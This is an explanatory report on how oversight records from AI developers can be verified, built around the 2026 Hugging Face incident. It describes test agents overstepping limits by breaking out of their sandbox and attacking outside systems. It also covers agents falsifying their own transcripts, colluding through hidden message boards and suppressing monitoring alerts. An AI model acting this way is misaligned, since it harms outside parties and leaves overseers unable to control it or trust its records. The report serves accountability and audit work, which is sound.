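# AI oversight records that can be trusted when the developer is under investigation

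## What records AI developers keep and what makes a record believable

AI oversight records are the files from which an outsider can work out how a company trained an AI model, how the model behaved in safety tests and what went wrong once people were using it. The developer (the company that trains and runs the model) writes most of these files and keeps them on its own machines. Few people mind this until a regulator or court suspects the developer, because the evidence must then come from the party with the most reason to shape it. The verifier (the regulator, court, auditor or foreign state that must decide whether to believe a record) usually did not witness the events.

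The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models. They know least about models that companies use only internally.

### What each stage of a model's life leaves behind

A large model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, inside a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer collects and cleans a very large amount of text and other data, then feeds it through the program on thousands of specialised chips. Training software adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips carry out. At intervals they save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that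 they can resume after a crash. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months. In post-training, engineers refine the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples and by rewarding good outputs, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results.

Commercial developers publish few records of how they build their models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published nearly all of theirs for the family of mid-sized models described in *Olmo 3*: the data, the code, the intermediate checkpoints, the training logs and the code for the tests. Their larger model has 32 billion weights and took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The main run used 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took about 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token.

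Their account also shows how untidy an honest record can be. Crashes interrupted the main run. For one later stage the team ran two versions side by side and merged them, and for another they tried four settings in parallel. In the last stage they lost at least a day out of about five to instability. After releasing the model, they went back to their best run, continued it for another 21 days and released the result as a new version. If a verifier asks such a team for "the training log", somebody has to choose which records to hand over.

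Testing produces evaluation results, usually scores, and logs of the individual runs behind them. Many tests now involve agents, models that plan and use software tools with little supervision. The log of an agent run is a transcript of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it received in response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, each use of a tool with its parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. A score omits nearly all of this. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), reading the logs is still not standard practice, because it takes time and money and evaluators face little accountability for skipping it.

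Once the model is in use, the developer collects user logs (what people asked and what the model answered), performance measurements and feedback. Incident reports, by contrast, exist only if someone noticed a problem and wrote it up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has urged companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

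### Why the developer might shape the record, and why it might not need to

Liability is the most obvious reason for a developer to avoid damaging records. A message in which engineers discuss a hazard shortly before launch is what an injured party's lawyer hopes to find. Competition matters as well, because a failed test can hold up a product while rivals release theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that even well-meaning companies face competitive incentives to give safety a lower priority, and cites press reports of leading developers falling short of safety commitments and rushing releases. The share price is a third reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, a bad test record could have undermined what they were telling both investors and governments. Axios' *OpenAI gets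 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe.

A developer can usually slant a record without writing anything false. *Position* (2026), a paper on common standards for AI documentation, lists methods that are more likely than lying: disclosing only the favourable measurements, or testing on an unrepresentative set of cases.

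A verifier should still be slow to infer guilt from missing records, because developers have real trade secrets and user logs contain other people's private conversations. Developers also have some incentives to keep better records. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers would gain from being able to prove which version of a model is running, since the same proof guards against tampering by insiders.

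Ordinary software faults also produce gaps that look just like concealment. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several harnesses, the programs that operate a model as an agent and write the transcript, and kept a separate log outside them. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single action per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, 19 of 28 transcripts in one set of runs lacked actions the model had tried to take. Nobody had tampered with these transcripts, and none of their entries were false. Of all 365 unaltered records that the team compared with its own log, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so the rate is weak evidence about other harnesses, but a reader could not tell from a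 transcript alone whether it was one of the 33.

### Five questions

A sceptical reader can put the same five questions to a training log, a test result or an incident report.

1. Who or what made the record? Its *origin* is the person, program or device that wrote it, together with anyone who was in a position to change it.
2. Has anyone altered it? A record has *integrity* if it is the same now as when its maker finished it.
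3. Is anything missing? A record has *completeness* if nothing that should be in it has been left out, which presupposes a rule, fixed beforehand, about what should be in it.
4. Was it true when written? That is *accuracy*.
5. Can someone check all this without trusting the developer? A record has *independent checkability* if the verifier can test the first four answers against something the developer neither produced nor controls.

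Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Their standards call for separate evidence for each, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao also insists on settling the rule about what belongs in the record before anyone opens it. A claim such as "our agent is safe" cannot be audited, because it names no policy, no period and no records that could settle it.

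A record's origin is an unusual question with AI because the model under test may have helped produce the record. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed an incident at OpenAI that July, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### Hashes and digital signatures

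Engineers have good tools for the second question and part of the first. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string, and according to the glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. If the hash program is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. So a developer can give a regulator the hash of a test log in March and keep the log private. If the developer has to produce the log in November, the regulator can compute its hash, and a match means that the same log existed in March.

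A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software uses the secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists three benefits: assurance of who signed, assurance that nobody has changed the data, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly disown the file later. A signature does not keep the file secret. The signer can also sign a revised version later, which is why the regulator needed the hash in March.

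The reliability of signed records depends on the mathematics behind the signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell whether any signature scheme is affected. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A developer signing records that a court may want in ten years has good reason to use the newer standards now.

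### A signed log with six runs missing

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent, with access to a company's payment system, will refuse to make a forged transfer. Engineers run the test 40 times. The agent refuses 34 times and makes the transfer six times. The regulator receives a log that contains only the 34 refusals, yet the log has the developer's valid signature and has not changed since the day of the test.

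The log's origin is clear, it has not been altered since it was signed, and each of its 34 entries is accurate. But it omits six failures, so a refusal rate of 85% appears as 100%. A manager may have removed the failures before signing, or the test program may have crashed whenever a transfer went through and saved only the runs that finished. The file would be identical in both cases, so the regulator could not determine from it which had happened.

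Each of the other properties can also fail on its own. If someone edits an entry after the log is signed, the log loses its integrity, but checking the signature will reveal the edit. If the test program counts any reply containing an apology as a refusal, the log can be inaccurate even if it contains all 40 runs and nobody has altered it. If the agent could write to the log, the regulator cannot know where any entry came from.

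An incomplete log is still useful, but mainly for disproving claims. Under Zhao's decision rule, one authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim that an agent always follows a policy, however many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Without either, the claim is undecidable. If even one of the six forged transfers had survived in the log, the regulator could have rejected the claim "our agent always refuses." But 34 refusals, or even 34,000, cannot establish that claim without evidence that the log is complete.

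A count of the runs from another source, such as the bill from a cloud company that rented out the chips, would have exposed the omission. Dai and colleagues measured how much such a second source helps. They first made one harness falsify its own log while sealing it with hashes. In 14 runs it dropped a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash check. Careful reading also missed more than half of the altered records, each of which had one carefully made change. The AI reader that best told altered from clean flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones; panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. On a further set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing each record with the team's outside log caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

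That is strong evidence for having a second writer, but the researchers owned the second log. In a real investigation, the developer may own both. Zhao describes an invented firm in which the agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log, so when all three logs match on an email, the evidence does not depend on the agent's log alone. But the firm owns all three logs, and its own staff export them. The arrangement guards well against a faulty agent but rather poorly against a firm that wants to alter its records, which is presumably why Zhao also wants an outside party to hold a reference point for the agent's log.

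### Declared and undeclared uses of computing power

Besides leaving out test runs, a developer could leave out an entire model. Baker and colleagues, writing about agreements between states, divide the verifier's work into two jobs with this in mind. The first is to check the *declared* uses of computing power, those the developer has reported. The verifier has to establish that the developer did what it declared, and then that what it did was within the rules, since an honest declaration can still describe a violation. The second is to rule out *undeclared* uses, whether on chips the verifier knows about or in data centres that nobody has disclosed. If both checks succeed, every use complies.

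Checking declared work and detecting undeclared work require different evidence. A verifier can test a declaration by examining the model, data and code it describes, but has no such files to examine for a training run that nobody reported. Baker and colleagues therefore start from the chips, which are harder to hide than data or code and have fewer innocent uses than electricity, and ask whether the declared work accounts for all that the chips could have done. They also warn that the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer with something to hide will exploit the part where detection is least likely.

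Even an open developer's figures do not add up exactly. Ettinger and colleagues report a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, without interruption, their chips would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in the 44 or so days of the main run, but they processed 5.5 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the lost time to crashes and other engineering problems, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a verifier who had only the totals could not account for a fifth of the capacity.

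Baker and colleagues also limit their method to work on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Forty runs of a payment test might use a handful of chips for an afternoon, which is far too little for the method to detect. A verifier could therefore account for every large training run and still know nothing about the six missing test runs.

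## The Hugging Face incident and the records OpenAI held

The incident that brought METR into OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 began much like the imagined payment test, with OpenAI running agents through a test and keeping the logs. But this test involved tens of thousands of agents, and some of them broke into another company.

### The attack and its discovery

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI system. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information about the program that would score their work.

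Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion earlier that week by an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI took four more days to connect the intrusion with its own test, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face on the 16th to ask about the effects of the breach. On the 19th they found that agents had attacked one of OpenAI's own systems. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found while investigating, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both attacks were part of the same incident. So by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended.

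OpenAI neither wrote nor stored Hugging Face's logs, so they could be used to check OpenAI's account, much as an auditor who doubts a company's sales figures can ask its customers what they bought. The logs confirmed OpenAI's account on at least one point. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to 13 July, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders that day, and METR found that the agents' transcripts were consistent with that date.

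Evidence of this kind covers only the part of an incident that involves the other party's machines. A server log lists the requests that arrived, but not an agent's reasons for sending them or the instructions OpenAI had given it. Hugging Face also had its own reputation to consider, since its defences had failed. Some incidents have no counterparty at all. When the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure that month, OpenAI was the only company with logs of the break-in.

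### The terms of the outside investigation

At the end of July OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and METR published their report on 26 August. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

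The parties agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

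OpenAI asked for the seventh item on the agreed list. The other six resemble questions from a list METR had published shortly before, on what such an investigation could cover. The agreed list omits three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Nearly everything on the agreed list concerns the agents' conduct, though a regulator would mostly want to know about the company's.

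OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the internal system on 26 June, but the terms gave the investigators no way to check whether that was the first time. The window left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the later stages of the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July. The agreement covered the longer period, but in practice nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later.

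Inside the building, the team could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that the team could read what the model had done but not run it again to see whether it would do the same.

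OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to METR's statement, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text.

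### Three deliveries of evidence

The team had planned a single visit of two days. They went back twice because the first deliveries left too much out.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | 1.2 million |
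| 15–16 August | A further delivery of 1,196, partly overlapping; about 1,300 in all | Search for test runs that mentioned the main message board | 1.2 million |

How OpenAI chose the transcripts matters as much as how many there were. For the first 285, staff searched for terms linked to the steps of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds agents that did what the searcher already knows about. The third delivery followed a simpler rule, similar to one METR had proposed. It was to include every ExploitGym run by the two models from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board, so an outsider can state exactly what should be in it.

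OpenAI could have supplied a fuller set of data earlier. On 3 August METR sent it a detailed request for broader data, but said it was willing to publish using the existing data if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. It reversed that decision nine days later, after a test showed how large the gaps were.

### Testing for missing transcripts

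The test compared two records that OpenAI held of the same activity. Each message an agent posted appeared on the board, and the agent's transcript should also contain the action that posted it. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the origin of each one. If a message had no origin there, something was missing from the transcripts, so the share of messages with an origin was an estimate of how complete the transcripts were.

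On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some misses, it estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. To its credit, OpenAI sent METR this figure itself on 12 August and invited METR back to examine a more complete set.

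With about 1,300 transcripts, the searchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They attributed six more to agents in the set but couldn't find the action, usually because the transcript broke off early or a restart had erased part of it. One message remained unexplained. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that these transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, sampling error gives the second figure a range of about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation put the loss from restarts at 3–4%, which is consistent with the sample results.

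This is good evidence of completeness, and much better than a developer's assurance. But it depends on the board being a reliable basis for comparison, and the board also came from OpenAI. Agents that never used the board would have left nothing on it to trace. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same internal system, and METR found this plausible but did not check it closely. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board's contents, but could not rule it out.

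The team discovered the agents' falsifications, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, only when it examined the larger set on its third visit. Those it found were all obvious, small-scale trials. The team looked for subtler cases and found none, though a well-made falsification might not be visible in the transcript. If METR had published after the second visit, as OpenAI had at first preferred, the report would have overstated the transcripts' reliability.

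### What the investigators had to take on trust

Part of the record was gone before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was something to investigate. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal system, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system. OpenAI says this erased all the messages that agents had left there. Replacing a compromised system is ordinary repair work, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did it to hide the messages. METR saw one transcript from before the switch and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. For those ten days it had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

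OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The team saw no sign of redaction but had no way to prove there was none. Hashes of the transcripts given to an outside party in mid-July would at least have revealed any later changes.

The team had to reconstruct the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The team took times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock and interpolated the rest. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. Clock readings tend to cluster, so the check mostly tested stretches where they were plentiful.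 OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the team's times agreed with these to within a few minutes. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to establish which agents acted first, but in a lawsuit that depended on a particular hour, a lawyer could still challenge those from stretches with few clock readings.

The analysis of the transcripts was the weakest part of the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and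 it described one plainly malicious action without making clear that it was malicious. METR caught no outright lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

METR says that nobody could have done the work in that time without AI, and this is surely correct. Using another company's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Developers have a similar problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on AI systems to monitor the models they test. At these companies, an AI may write the first account of an incident.

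### The dispute over the terms

The main public criticism is that OpenAI chose what the outsiders could look at. Fortune pointed to the narrow date range in an article partly about what OpenAI had left out. California, which later sued, has dismissed OpenAI's public statements about the attack as self-serving.

Critics can find some of their best support in a footnote to METR's own report. METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and during the investigation its staff were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It also argues that the exercise set a strong precedent because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, answered their questions readily and shared more data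 on request.

METR's argument is stronger than its critics' on the facts within the agreed scope. Its report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company, which is unflattering to OpenAI, and discloses the gaps in its evidence in enough detail for readers to judge them. But the critics are right about the scope itself. OpenAI had to consent to every expansion of the evidence, and METR could not have answered questions the agreement excluded, however many transcripts it received.

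OpenAI claims in its own 37-page technical report, published the same day, that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If true, this would help to reassure customers and might help in court. But METR did not see the report before publication, and the terms of its review excluded both the report's claims and the safeguards. METR said only that one safeguard, a set of filters against cyberattacks that OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Under proposals for a standing investigation body, someone other than the developer would choose the questions.

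### A preservation letter and two subpoenas

On 3 August, before METR finished, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, internal reviews, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and any concerns about the safety of its testing. The attorneys general warned that failure to preserve the material could lead to penalties for spoliation (destroying or failing to keep evidence one had a duty to keep). They also demanded protection for staff who reported wrongdoing, and asked OpenAI to stop this type of test until it could show it had the risks under control.

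The attorneys general had to rely on press reports, OpenAI's public statements and Hugging Face's interim technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. These sources were enough to justify an investigation, but they left the attorneys general with at least one doubtful claim, that the agents had broken in to steal an answer key. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, later concluded that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. The letter also came four weeks after the switch that erased the first message board, too late for its request to preserve evidence to save that board.

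The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* followed on 20 August, with 16 requests and a deadline of 14 September. It covers much of what METR's terms excluded. Alabama requested a description of the safety measures around the test, the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, evidence of the harm to others, and all documents about other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's agents, whatever their date.

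Alabama relies on legal obligations rather than statistical checks to get complete records from OpenAI. OpenAI must hand over every version of each document. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when and why. If it withholds anything as legally privileged, it must list what it withheld and on what grounds. An employee must then swear that the search was complete and that nobody has concealed or falsified anything, and must name people who could testify to this. Swearing falsely would put that employee at legal risk, which gives them a strong reason to make sure the search is thorough.

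But the oath covers only documents that exist, so an employee could truthfully swear that OpenAI had handed over every transcript even though restarts had wiped parts of many of them. METR's tracing test can reveal a loss of that kind that an affidavit would not. But METR could only ask for data, while Alabama can demand it. An investigator with both the subpoena and the test would be better placed than METR or Alabama was.

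The subpoena also asks OpenAI to compute a hash of each file when it prepares the files for delivery. The hashes would expose any later changes, but not changes made in the weeks between the attack and that point. Alabama would also face the problem of volume. A single transcript of two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 3,000 printed pages, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts. Any attorney general who received them all would probably need an AI to read them, and would then have to defend that AI's reliability in court.

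California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

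California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with only a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, California received far less than METR, whose three investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Disabling monitoring would create further gaps in the records, because monitoring produces no record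 while it is off.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which OpenAI pointed out that it had published a detailed technical report, notified affected organisations and "commissioned and published a separate independent report."

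"Commissioned" is a strong word for an investigation that METR carried out unpaid and published itself, but it is fair in that OpenAI chose the investigation's dates. In these statements, OpenAI did not address the allegation about what it had sent in response to the subpoenas. Its general defence may be true and still leave that allegation unanswered, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident while withholding documents about the others.

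According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases are public. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several from the complaint, including incidents at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Those organisations may have their own logs, so investigators could repeat the comparison that Hugging Face's logs made possible.

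For incidents that never left OpenAI's network, the figure of 80 depends entirely on OpenAI's own detection and its definition of losing control. OpenAI missed the largest known case until Hugging Face's disclosure. METR's findings cannot help verify the figure, because its terms excluded the question of a wider pattern.

Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At the start of December, the suit was less than three weeks old and no court had yet tested the accusations.

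## What the law requires developers to record and report

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two laws already imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act had required them to document their models and report serious incidents since August 2025, although the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026. A third law, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws depend on records that the developer writes and, for the most part, keeps.

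### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The duties for large models begin at a set number of training operations, which in the EU is 10^25. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk". The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and that the Commission can amend the criteria, including the threshold, as the technology develops.

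In California and New York, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release. A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

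Training the model in *Olmo 3* took about 10^24 operations. A training run on the same cluster would take well over a year to reach the EU's threshold and about twelve years to reach the American one. The developer of a model between the two thresholds has incident duties in Europe but none in California or New York. Both thresholds are rough guides to danger, since a developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model and stay below them.

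The developer counts its own compute, and checking that count is the job of compute accounting. SB 53 at least addresses the problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

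The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on use rather than size. It includes AI that screens job applicants, identifies people at a distance, or serves as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires that such a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act lets the developer choose which data to record, except in systems for remote biometric identification. Those must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match,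 and who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the developer to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, according to a guide to the Act by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. If a regulator opens a case two years after an event, the developer may no longer have the logs, even though it still has a full description of the logging system.

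None of these requirements apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the rules start for its category is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

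Once the rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 protects evidence by barring the developer from altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes before it has informed the authorities. OpenAI erased the first message board when it replaced an internal system on 6 July. Article 73 would not have covered that system, but a similar rule for test infrastructure would have given a regulator the chance to ask for a copy.

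### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation includes the number of operations used in training. Developers of models with systemic risk must also track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

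The Act leaves "undue delay" undefined. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies deadlines. A developer that signs it promises an initial report within:

- two days, if its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
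- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They keep the information they gathered for at least five years, and descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for ten years after release.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Developers may use it to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply, and the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

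The Commission has stronger powers to check developers than to receive reports from them. Under Article 91 it can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself. Detailed rules for these evaluations, including how independent experts are selected, entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The law firm CMS noted that, under the draft rules, the Commission could demand access to source code, weights and the infrastructure on which the model runs. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

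When the same company builds both the model and the product, as with most leading chatbots, the AI Office now usually supervises the product too. The Digital Omnibus lets the Office's officials copy records, question staff and seal premises. They can also order the company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. They can enter only premises in the EU, but they can also inspect remotely.

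The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A formal decision requires it to answer, and the Office warns it that an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. An investigator worried about missing test runs would want the formal decision.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to an incident like OpenAI's. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model. But Article 55's duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risk from a model's development. The Commission could reasonably ask a developer with models already on the market what went wrong while it was building the next one, but the developer would have an argument for refusing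 to answer.

### California, New York and the federal government

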